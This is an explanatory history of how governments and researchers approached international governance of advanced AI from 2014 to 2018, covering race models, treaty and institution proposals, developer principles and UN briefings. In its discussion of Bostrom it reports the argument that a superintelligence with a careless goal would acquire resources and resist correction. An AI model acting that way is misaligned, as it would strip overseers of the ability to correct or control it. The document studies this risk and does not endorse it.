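# How governments responded to calls for international governance of advanced AI, 2014 to 2018

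## Advanced AI as a question for governments in 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that people ordinarily think require intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. From 2014, some researchers and public figures argued that the field might one day produce machines as capable as people, or far more so, and that governments should prepare for this jointly. By 2018 the argument had reached the White House, Congress, foreign ministries, parliaments, the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. Officials there were already dealing with more ordinary forms of AI, such as self-driving cars, drones and software that makes decisions about people. Both subjects are called AI, so the terms need some care.

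Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a limited set of tasks. Every AI product on sale in 2014 was narrow. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was hypothetical. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies, described it as a system whose behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. "Advanced AI" includes general AI, superintelligence and the systems leading up to them.

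The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) defines an existential risk as one that could kill off humanity early or permanently ruin most of what it might otherwise achieve. A catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild society would also count. The project's list of such risks includes AI, nuclear war, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics.

The case for putting AI on such a list came largely from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) identifies two claims central to its argument. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have a sensible one. The second is that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and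 acquiring resources. Together, the claims imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly specified goal would have both reasons to resist correction and the ability to do so.

Bostrom also thought the change might come fast. He modelled growth in a system's intelligence as optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Once the system does most of the improving itself, optimisation power rises with its ability and growth could run away, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion. Brundage sets out three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology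 strongly speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines just as it limits humans. The disagreement mattered to governments because they could respond to problems as they appeared if progress was slow, but would have to rely on preparations already in place if there was an explosion.

### What AI could do, and how far off general AI seemed

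Narrow AI was improving quickly. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best system's error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

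Neither result showed general ability. AlphaGo could only play Go, and image systems that outscored people could still identify obviously random noise as a specific object with high confidence. The Council saw "a broad chasm" between such systems and general AI, because each narrow problem had needed its own methods and decades of attempts to generalize narrow solutions had made little progress.

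The Council endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Individual estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The Council also noted that the field had a history of being too optimistic. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

Bostrom's reading of expert opinion sounds more urgent but is not very different. As Brundage quotes him, human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, with some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Mid-century was also decades away, at about 35 years. People who roughly agreed on the date could therefore disagree completely about whether it called for any action yet. Bostrom and those who agreed with him held that the safety problem was hard enough to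 need all of that time.

### Why one government might not be enough

The simplest reason for joint action is that the effects of advanced AI would cross borders. A country can regulate its own laboratories, but this does not protect it from a system built elsewhere.

A further argument comes from economics. A public good is something everyone benefits from whether or not they paid for it, so private companies tend to supply too little. A government can make up the shortfall within its own country, but nobody has that power between countries, so the Global Priorities Project expected individual nations to underinvest in reducing existential risks.

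Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, took the argument further using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods by what it takes to supply them. Some need only a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and at least one country will probably find it worth doing. Others, such as nuclear non-proliferation, need mutual restraint, with every country holding back from something that would benefit it. Wulfsohn put the technical work of making a superintelligence safe in the single-best-effort class. He put the political problem of keeping whoever controls such a system from using it to benefit one country or faction in the mutual-restraint class, where agreements are hard to enforce.

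If states expect the first to develop advanced AI to gain a large strategic advantage, each has a motive to hurry, which leaves less time for safety work that a country might gladly have done on its own. The main limit of this analysis, which Wulfsohn acknowledged, is that it assumes governments are driving development, when in 2016 companies were.

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to cut safety in order to finish first. Bostrom discussed them in a late chapter of his book, and *Superintelligence 28*, a guide written for an online reading group, goes through his model. Each team's performance depends on its capability and is reduced by the precautions it takes. When several teams are close and the winner gains a great deal, each takes fewer precautions to improve its odds. The guide points out a flaw in the simple version: if precautions did nothing but reduce performance, no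 team would take any, even without a race. Because a winner gains nothing if it destroys the world, competitors should still want some safety, though less than they would choose without rivals.

Brundage, whose comments the guide reproduces, doubted that safety and capability conflicted so clearly in practice. Customers might reward careful firms, and systems designed to work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful at all. These are fair doubts about how strong the conflict is, but they do less to show that it is absent. The argument for coordination requires only that the conflict affects some competitors some of the time.

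### The public calls of 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Hawking, Russell and colleagues 2014). They started from a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. Success in creating AI, they wrote, would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared the world's attitude to AI with being told that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on.

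They complained that little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes, which they named. Three of the four authors sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The article ends with an appeal for "all of us" to ask what we can do now. It mentions governments only in passing, as military buyers of autonomous weapons, and reports the campaign for a treaty banning such weapons without adding a request of its own.

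Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more to say about politics, but in very abstract terms. It proposes a common good principle, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. It also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. It favours early collaboration because parties find it easier to agree on fair shares before they know who is ahead. It gives governments no obvious means of putting the common good principle into practice. Brundage called the book the best work on its subject to date, but found that it "offers little in the way of concrete suggestions" for acting on its concerns. He saw the common good principle as something to instil in AI researchers.

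The open letter of January 2015 drew far more signatories. It followed a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dated 11 January, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories, and thousands more people signed later. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists signatories including the three founders of DeepMind, the heads of AI research at Facebook and elsewhere, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter makes its request in one sentence, which recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial".

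Even researchers who doubted the idea of superintelligence could easily sign that. Bengio signed it in the same month that he told a journalist why he doubted the idea. The list of signatories is good evidence that leading researchers thought safety research worthwhile, but it is little evidence of how many feared extinction and no evidence of whether they wanted governments involved.

A longer attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), justified work on general AI by analogy with home insurance, arguing that the probability of successfully building it need only be non-negligible, not high, to warrant a modest investment. The document discussed policy only in its part on short-term priorities, as questions for scholars. These included whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced and how governments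 should bring in expertise, perhaps through a committee. It also suggested criteria for judging any policy, including whether others can verify compliance and whether the policy can adapt as circumstances change. The part on long-term AI covers four technical topics (verification, validity, security and control) and does not discuss what states should do, individually or together.

On 15 January Musk followed with a private donation of $10 million for research grants along the letter's lines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported both the donation and the Puerto Rico meeting. None of the three calls had put a definite request to a government. Researchers began speaking to officials directly soon afterwards, with a briefing for diplomats at the United Nations in October 2015 and submissions to the White House in 2016.

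### A ladder of possible responses

A government that took the matter seriously could respond in six broad ways. These can be roughly ordered by how much of its freedom to act alone a state tends to give up.

- **Monitoring.** Officials follow the technology. Milestone monitoring is a stricter form, in which they settle beforehand on technical achievements that would signal the approach of general AI and then watch for them.
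- **Funding research.** A state pays for work on safety or on the consequences of AI, as the open letter wanted somebody to do.
- **Exchanging information.** Governments tell each other what they know about progress, risks or accidents.
- **Soft law.** States adopt principles, guidelines or declarations that carry no legal obligation.
- **A standing institution.** States set up a permanent body with staff and a remit. One idea the Global Priorities Project discussed was a UN office for reducing existential risk.
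- **A treaty.** States accept obligations that bind them in law.

A state can monitor and fund research entirely by itself. International coordination, meaning anything states do jointly about AI, normally starts with exchanging information.

Barrett's classification gives some idea of how strong a commitment a given problem requires from states. Where countries merely need to do the same thing, as with standards for measuring time, non-binding resolutions often suffice because no country gains much by deviating. Mutual restraint is harder to achieve, and Barrett lists treaties, norms and customary law as ways to do it. Wulfsohn thought an enforceable treaty could work but noted that countries would still have to choose to join it. He took some encouragement from the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when a nuclear power was fighting a state without them.

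The order is only approximate. A vague treaty may constrain a government less than detailed guidelines that its trading partners watch closely, and one agreement can occupy several rungs at once.

### Events from 2014 to 2018

Governments became more active on AI from 2016, mostly at the national level. In the United States, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) two months after the Council's general report, and under the next president it chartered a new committee to coordinate federal work on AI. Other countries made their own appointments and plans. In August 2018, Creighton's *Governing AI* found that these efforts had not yet grown into an international framework. Jade Leung, a researcher in Oxford's Governance of AI Program, told Creighton that the field still lacked sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near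 term.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and colleagues publish their article on the risks of AI |
| Summer 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears |
| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico and release the open letter on research priorities |
| October 2015 | Researchers brief diplomats at the United Nations |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol at Go |
| May 2016 | The US government charters an interagency subcommittee on machine learning and AI |
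| June 2016 | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asks the public for comments on AI and receives 161 responses |
| 12 October 2016 | The National Science and Technology Council issues its report on the future of AI |
| 20 December 2016 | The White House publishes its report on AI and the economy |
| 2017 | The Global Priorities Project publishes its report on existential risk, with money from Finland's foreign ministry |
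| July 2017 | China's State Council issues a national plan for AI development |
| 2017 | The United Arab Emirates appoints a minister for AI, the first in the world |
| 2018 | The White House charters the Select Committee on AI |

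## The proposals for international governance and how they were meant to work

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers' proposals ranged from a binding treaty with inspectors to a one-sentence promise between developers. Many were meant to address the fear that competitors would cut safety to finish first. A short mathematical model is a precise version of that fear, and it gives some idea of what an agreement would have to change.

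### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

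Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To do so, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety, because it must also make up the gap in capability. Winning in this way is worth about s − d to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the probability that the leader succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

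s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result and justify it briefly in words.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer that roughly one-in-five chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. Halving enmity to 0.5 lets the leader choose s = 0.8, which cuts the risk by two-thirds, to 20 percent, with no change in the technology. The runner-up would then have to cut its safety to 0.4 to win, so winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). At e = 0.4 or below, the leader can take every precaution.

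Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over capabilities drawn at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. For two teams with e = 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give an average risk of 42 percent when every team knows all teams' capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and zero when none knows even its own. With five teams and full information, the risk rises to about 67 percent.

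Ignorance helps because a team that knows nothing about capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting its safety a little. A team that knows it is close behind the leader also knows how small a cut would put it in front. This is awkward for anyone who wants governments to start by telling each other about their progress. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop of the non-profit Foresight Institute, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, including Armstrong, judged that in practice the main effect of sharing information would probably be greater trust. The judgement is plausible, but it does not come from the model.

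The model leaves out a great deal, including three things the paper mentions: uncertain information about capability, enmity that differs between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds step by step. It also excludes teams so hostile that they would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. Each team's capability is fixed, so no team can take the lead by spending more.

The model's most important omission for international governance is governments. Nobody can inspect or punish a team, and the teams cannot change their level of enmity through negotiation. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. The discussion also raised Brundage's doubt about whether safety and capability conflict as clearly as the model assumes. The model shows which changes would make a race less dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

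Armstrong and colleagues listed practical ways to reduce enmity: building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging teams into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They said developers who trusted each other might agree to take more precautions than competition alone would allow, but did not say who would enforce such an agreement.

### Binding treaties and the problem of inspection

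*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson 2013) did address enforcement. Grant Wilson, who worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that could later cover other technologies. He wanted every state to join because dangerous work could otherwise move to places where the rules did not apply. He cited Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first person to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson also feared that countries competing without common rules would put speed ahead of safeguards.

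The treaty's main obligation would rest on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious hazard before scientists have established how likely it is. Wilson pointed out that some existing treaties use weak versions of this principle. The UN climate convention says uncertainty is no reason to postpone action, but that does not oblige anyone to act. A World Trade Organization agreement lets members restrict trade when the evidence on a health risk is incomplete, so protection varies from country to country. He preferred the convention on trade in endangered species, under which uncertainty creates a duty to protect.

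In Wilson's version, a body of experts would decide whether the evidence about a technology gave "reasonable grounds for concern". If it did, states would have to regulate or prohibit the technology, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. When nobody could estimate a risk's probability, the experts could consider the worst case and require precautions that cost little. His example for AI was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons.

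The experts would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could issue permits, impose bans and set laboratory rules, although states could overrule them by a majority or two-thirds vote. They could also draft changes to the treaty. Once enough members had voted for a change, it would bind every member, including those that had voted against it. Wilson took this procedure from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

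Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register with an international authority, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors. Those that broke the safety rules would face large fines, and governments would pay for significant damage caused by their lax supervision. Wilson suggested either science courts in each country or an international court to which ordinary citizens could bring cases. Another body would decide whether scientists had to remove dangerous details from their publications.

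Most of this suits biology better than AI. Wilson considered bioengineering the only immediate danger of the three, and his examples of control are mostly biological, such as tracking DNA synthesisers and requiring secure laboratories for the deadliest pathogens. He also conceded that states would probably refuse to impose widespread regulation on entirely "speculative" risks, so he proposed imposing duties only once there were grounds for concern. For general AI that might take a long time, because sceptics could say there were no such grounds while nobody knew how to build it. The worst-case rule avoids this problem, but it applies only to cheap precautions.

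There was also no obvious organisation to run the treaty. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered the UN Environment Programme but thought AI seemed to fall outside its mandate. They suggested a new international body might be best. They sought support for their work on treaties through a crowdfunding campaign, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute advertised on its website.

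A later proposal dealt with AI alone. *Beyond MAD?*, by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, called for a Benevolent AGI Treaty, under which the leading industrial nations would collaborate on general AI and its safety under the UN. A global task force would monitor research around the world and enforce safety guidelines. Duettmann and colleagues described the plan sympathetically, but their comparison with nuclear weapons explains why the task force would struggle. Inspectors can distinguish the resources used to enrich material for weapons from civilian ones, and satellites can watch the sites because they are large. Dangerous AI research is harder to detect because it looks much like useful AI research, and since nobody knew how much hardware general AI would need, inspectors would not know how big a facility to look for.

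One way round this, which Duettmann and colleagues quoted from an earlier Foresight report, was to sort AI systems into levels and agree on which to permit. States might, for example, prohibit systems that improve themselves and restrict advanced hardware. According to the earlier report, hardware would be relatively easy to monitor, but many limits on software would be hard to enforce. That is a serious problem for any treaty on general AI, because a state that cannot check whether its rivals are complying has the same reason to hurry as before.

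Duettmann and colleagues also warned that if one country seemed close to general AI, its adversaries would have a strong incentive to stop it, "potentially at all costs". The country might insist that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would have trouble proving this. A treaty that could not settle such suspicions might fail to prevent a war even if every member kept its promises.

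### An organisation that would begin with soft law

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that AI would eventually need strong international oversight but thought it hopeless to begin there. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a body of states that would also draw on experts from industry and universities. They focused mostly on existing and near-term AI, such as self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and systems that discriminate against people, and mentioned existential threats only in passing. They mainly wanted countries to start talking before each had adopted its own rules, which might then be politically difficult to withdraw.

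Following the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, they called law hard when it is precise, creates binding obligations and gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it. They considered law that falls short in any of these ways soft to some degree, which is a broader definition of soft law than rules without legal force.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith made a strong case for hard law. They argued that violations would be difficult to detect because few governments could keep up with the technology. Countries would be tempted to cheat as AI changed their competitive positions, and one country's policy would affect others. They concluded that powerful collective oversight would "probably be indispensable" in the long run.

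But Erdélyi and Goldsmith saw several obstacles to starting with a formal organisation. AI matters to national security, so states would be reluctant to hand decisions to an outside body. States also tend to be secretive about technologies that might decide their fate. Powerful countries would probably want different rules, and nobody could yet say what problems the rules would have to solve. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore proposed that the organisation begin informally, with a small administration, and issue recommendations, guidelines and standards. It could become more formal later if its members agreed, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it gradually turned into the World Trade Organization. They also noted that some informal bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, have been effective without becoming formal.

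At first, members would have no binding obligations and nobody would check on them, so the organisation would depend on governments seeing its guidelines as legitimate. Erdélyi and Goldsmith described several ways international rules lose that legitimacy. Groups with different interests may fight over what the problem is. People with influence at home may block rules they had no part in negotiating. Negotiators may settle on vague language, which each country then interprets in its own way.

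This plan is sensible for problems that governments can correct as they go along, but less convincing for a race to superintelligence. Members would be more tempted to break an agreement as superintelligence got closer, which is when they would most need the enforcement powers that the organisation had put off creating. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wrote of AI that "We must get it right the first time", but they offered no mechanism that would make members accept harder rules in time. They acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether states would ever want to go further.

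### Joint research projects

States could also avoid a race by building advanced AI together. Bostrom argued for this in *Superintelligence*, largely on the basis of the race model. Developers who collaborate have less reason to hurry, can spend more on safety and can share ideas about how to control what they build. He also thought collaboration would reduce the risk of conflict and make a fair division of the benefits more likely.

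Bostrom described collaboration at several scales. Two teams might pool their work, companies might merge, or states might set up a large international project. He mentioned CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for the largest version, but thought the security implications of superintelligence would require a much more closed project. The scientists might even have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. Such controls would help keep members honest, but they would not restrain a country that stayed out and ran its own project.

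The common good principle was meant to settle who benefits. Bostrom's most practical suggestion for applying it was for companies to promise to share with all of humanity any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. A company gives up almost nothing by promising this early, when such profits are very unlikely. That makes the promise easy to obtain, but weak evidence of what the company would do if it made the money. Bostrom thought states could similarly agree that any country whose economy exceeded a very high share of world output, such as 90 percent, would distribute the excess.

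Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, also used CERN as a model, but for advancing AI research. In a New York Times article in July 2017, he argued that AI was stuck because university laboratories were too small to solve its hardest problems and companies concentrated on work that would pay off sooner. He wanted an international effort on the scale of CERN, with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, whose results would be a public good. He suggested teaching machines to read as its mission. Marcus took up international regulation only later, when he and Anka Reuel called for an international agency for AI, as The Regulatory Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI* mentions.

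Members of Marcus's project would contribute money and people and share their findings. They would not have to limit their own research, so there would be little to verify. Marcus mainly wanted faster progress, and success might have brought general AI closer without making it safer. In the race model, merging teams reduces risk only if the members stop competing outside the project.

Duettmann and colleagues thought that "a CERN for AI" might encourage cooperation but doubted that it would outweigh the incentives to compete. They compared it with the International Space Station, which attracts partners partly because a joint project can often outspend anyone who stays out. Few could afford to work in space alone. They thought it unlikely, but possible, that even a small group could afford to build general AI. If one could, countries and companies would have less reason to join.

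### Principles for developers

The Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico meeting, organised another conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The conference produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. The principle on race avoidance is that "teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another repeats Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word and adds that superintelligence should not be developed for the benefit of one state or organisation.

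The race-avoidance principle applies to development teams and places no obligations on governments. It does not specify the safety standards, so it would be hard to show that a team had fallen below them, and it creates no body to check. In the race model, a runner-up with high enmity would still gain by breaking the principle. The principle is valuable mostly because people from competing laboratories agreed publicly that a race would be dangerous, which makes it harder for any of them to defend one later.

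A company can also make a more specific promise. In its 2018 charter, the AI laboratory OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general AI before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In the model's terms, OpenAI was declaring very little enmity towards such a rival. But under the charter, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies. Duettmann and colleagues welcomed public commitments like this because outsiders can hold an organisation to them. They doubted that social pressure alone would be enough for general AI, because the stakes would be very high and there might be no chance to learn from a mistake.

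In August 2018 the California legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution by Assembly member Kevin Kiley supporting the Asilomar principles. Few ideas about superintelligence had received such official recognition. However, the resolution only expressed support. It imposed no duties on AI companies, including those based in California, and could not commit the United States to anything internationally.

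### Building trust before building institutions

The 2018 Foresight workshop had about fifty participants from AI laboratories, universities, companies and non-profit organisations, and none listed a government as their affiliation. Their report mainly gives advice on how to make an international institution possible, rather than a plan for one. Duettmann and colleagues recommended that countries and developers first cooperate on concrete problems with lower stakes, so that they would have experience and working relationships to draw on later. For example, China and the United States might begin with the safety of self-driving cars. Researchers could develop shared curricula and benchmarks, and experts and decision-makers from different countries could get to know each other well enough to coordinate quickly in a crisis.

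The authors had little faith in governments to lead this effort. They argued that large institutions are slow and that committees have a poor record of carrying out long plans. They also thought that states had arguably pursued the wrong goals in the nuclear arms race. They hoped that researchers and companies would develop safety norms first, and that states would enforce them later.

They had some reason to think this could work. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum, Wilson's co-author, identified 45 projects trying to build general AI. Almost all were in the United States or countries allied with it, with just over half in the United States. Relatively few had military connections, and many shared staff or worked together. An agreement among a small number of organisations could therefore have covered most of the field. But the survey captured only one point in time, and Duettmann and colleagues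 themselves expected AI development to become cheaper and more widespread.

Their approach requires very little of anyone at first, so it is easy to begin. But it does not specify when there would be enough trust to move on to binding commitments, or who would decide. If the norms eventually had to be enforced by governments, someone would still have to persuade governments to do it. Their own low opinion of governments gives little reason to expect that to be easy.

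### Research that stopped short of institutional design

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), some of the best-known researchers in the field, chose to identify qualities that any good policy on superintelligence should have rather than design an institution. Their paper *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they first circulated in 2016, groups these qualities, or desiderata, under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

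The paper's advice was meant to be useful to people with very different politics. One person might think that states should do a great deal about economic inequality, and another that they should do very little. The paper describes how the arrival of superintelligence should shift each person's view from where it started, without trying to settle who is right. This is called a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a set of arrows, one at every point, each showing a direction of movement. The paper leaves out advice that would be self-defeating if everyone followed it. For instance, superintelligence might give two actors stronger reasons to harm each other, but neither would want a general rule in favour of more attacks.

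They thought that coordination, among other things, would matter more than usual. Superintelligence might help people invent a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity, and stopping its spread could require "extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance, restraint, and cooperation". They suggested that governments practise coordinating by solving existing global problems, and that international forums spend more time on hypothetical ones.

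The paper also raises a very different option: preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, so that it could stabilise the world if coordination was about to fail. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also give one actor the sort of power that the common good principle was supposed to keep from serving a single group. The paper doesn't choose between the two options, and leaves concrete policies to further work.

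Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in August 2018, is similarly cautious. It divides the subject into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the ideal form of governance. It consists largely of questions for researchers, including how states might avoid a race and how they might verify an agreement.

This restraint was defensible, because researchers in 2018 did not know who was likely to build general AI, how quickly it would arrive or what inspectors could detect, and the right institution depends on all three. A detailed treaty might have addressed the wrong problem. But a government official who accepted everything in these papers would still have had no text to negotiate and no organisation to join. The gap lasted well beyond 2018. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, found more organised work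 on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

### The proposals compared

None of these proposals named a government that had agreed to put it forward. States supported other ideas about AI in these years, including a ban on autonomous weapons and the International Panel on AI that Canada and France announced in 2018, but neither was designed to govern general AI. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's report on existential risk.

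The table places each proposal on the ladder of responses, from treaties down to work that recommended no particular arrangement.

| Proposal | Rung on the ladder | How members' compliance would be checked | Government sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies (2013) | Treaty, with a standing body of experts | Registration and inspection of laboratories, and a court | None named |
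| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's Benevolent AGI Treaty | Treaty | A global task force | None named |
| Bostrom's international collaboration (2014) | Standing institution in its largest form | Tight control inside the project | None named |
| Marcus's "CERN for AI" (2017) | Funding research, through a standing institution | Little to check | None named |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International Artificial Intelligence Organization (2018) | Soft law, through a standing institution that might later gain binding powers | No checks at first | None named |
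| Asilomar race-avoidance principle (2017) | Outside the ladder, as an agreement among developers | No checks | None, though the California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 |
| Foresight workshop recommendations (2018) | Exchanging information, with norms to follow | Public accountability and social pressure | None named |
| Bostrom and colleagues' policy desiderata (2016 to 2020) | None, as a set of criteria for judging policies | Not applicable | None named, though the European Research Council helped to fund the work |
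| Dafoe's research agenda (2018) | None, as a list of research questions | Not applicable | None named |

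## Researchers' briefings to diplomats and foreign ministries

No government sponsored any of the proposals that researchers wrote in these years, but officials consulted some of the researchers. Two from Oxford wrote a chapter for the British government's chief scientist in 2014. Bostrom and Tegmark briefed diplomats at the United Nations in October 2015. An Oxford team, with money from Finland, spent much of 2016 choosing priorities for the Finnish foreign ministry. None of the three cases produced a government commitment on general AI.

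### The United Nations meeting of October 2015

Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). It was a side event, held alongside the General Assembly but outside its formal business, so delegates had nothing to vote on. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) put the attendance at 130 people from more than 65 countries.

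Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), published on 12 October, places the talk in the previous week. Some press reports, including one by the technology site Gizmodo, wrongly date the meeting to 14 October, the day Tegmark (2015) posted a link to the video in *AI safety at the United Nations*.

The main subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Georgia was the first country to adopt a national plan for such risks with UNICRI's support, and it wanted to share its experience. UNICRI also helped the European Commission run an EU-funded programme on CBRN risks in more than 50 countries. It therefore had a network of officials used to discussing dangerous technologies, and it had recently started its own programme on AI and robotics. Combining the two subjects probably gave Bostrom and Tegmark a larger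 diplomatic audience than a meeting on superintelligence alone would have attracted. AI came second, however, and in the recording Tegmark begins almost two hours in, with Bostrom following 20 minutes later.

Tegmark described their subject as how to avoid AI risk. According to the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom told the delegates that over the next century human activity threatened humanity's future far more than natural disasters did. People had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but in this century they would introduce entirely new dangers, mostly through future technologies. The written accounts by UNICRI, the school and Tegmark mention no specific request to governments.

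In its summary of the meeting, UNICRI wrote that AI and autonomous robots would have "considerable appeal for terrorist organisations or other non-state actors", particularly as a way of delivering CBRN materials. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a collective responsibility to prevent the deliberate misuse of new technology. Bostrom's central fear was of a very capable system with a carelessly specified goal. That danger does not depend on misuse, so keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists would not reduce it.

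Smith repeated one part of the researchers' case, that no country could make itself safe alone, but she applied it to a danger that governments already opposed. Agreeing with her therefore committed them to very little, whereas cooperation on general AI might have required the leading countries to restrain their own laboratories. UNICRI was also a crime institute and could work on terrorism without asking its member states for new powers.

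AI stayed on UNICRI's agenda after the meeting, mostly in this form. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, a talk in The Hague, UNICRI senior adviser Beridze (2016) illustrated the "new risks" with drones. One had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office carrying radioactive material, and others had flown over French nuclear sites at night. A single slide was titled "An Existential Risk?". Beridze also quoted the chair of a group of states concerned with CBRN risks, who in December 2015 had spoken of raising international awareness of what AI could do now and in future. When UNICRI returned to the General Assembly in October 2016, its event was about CBRN risks and terrorism, and its guest on emerging technology came from the company 1QBit.

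### UNICRI's centre in The Hague

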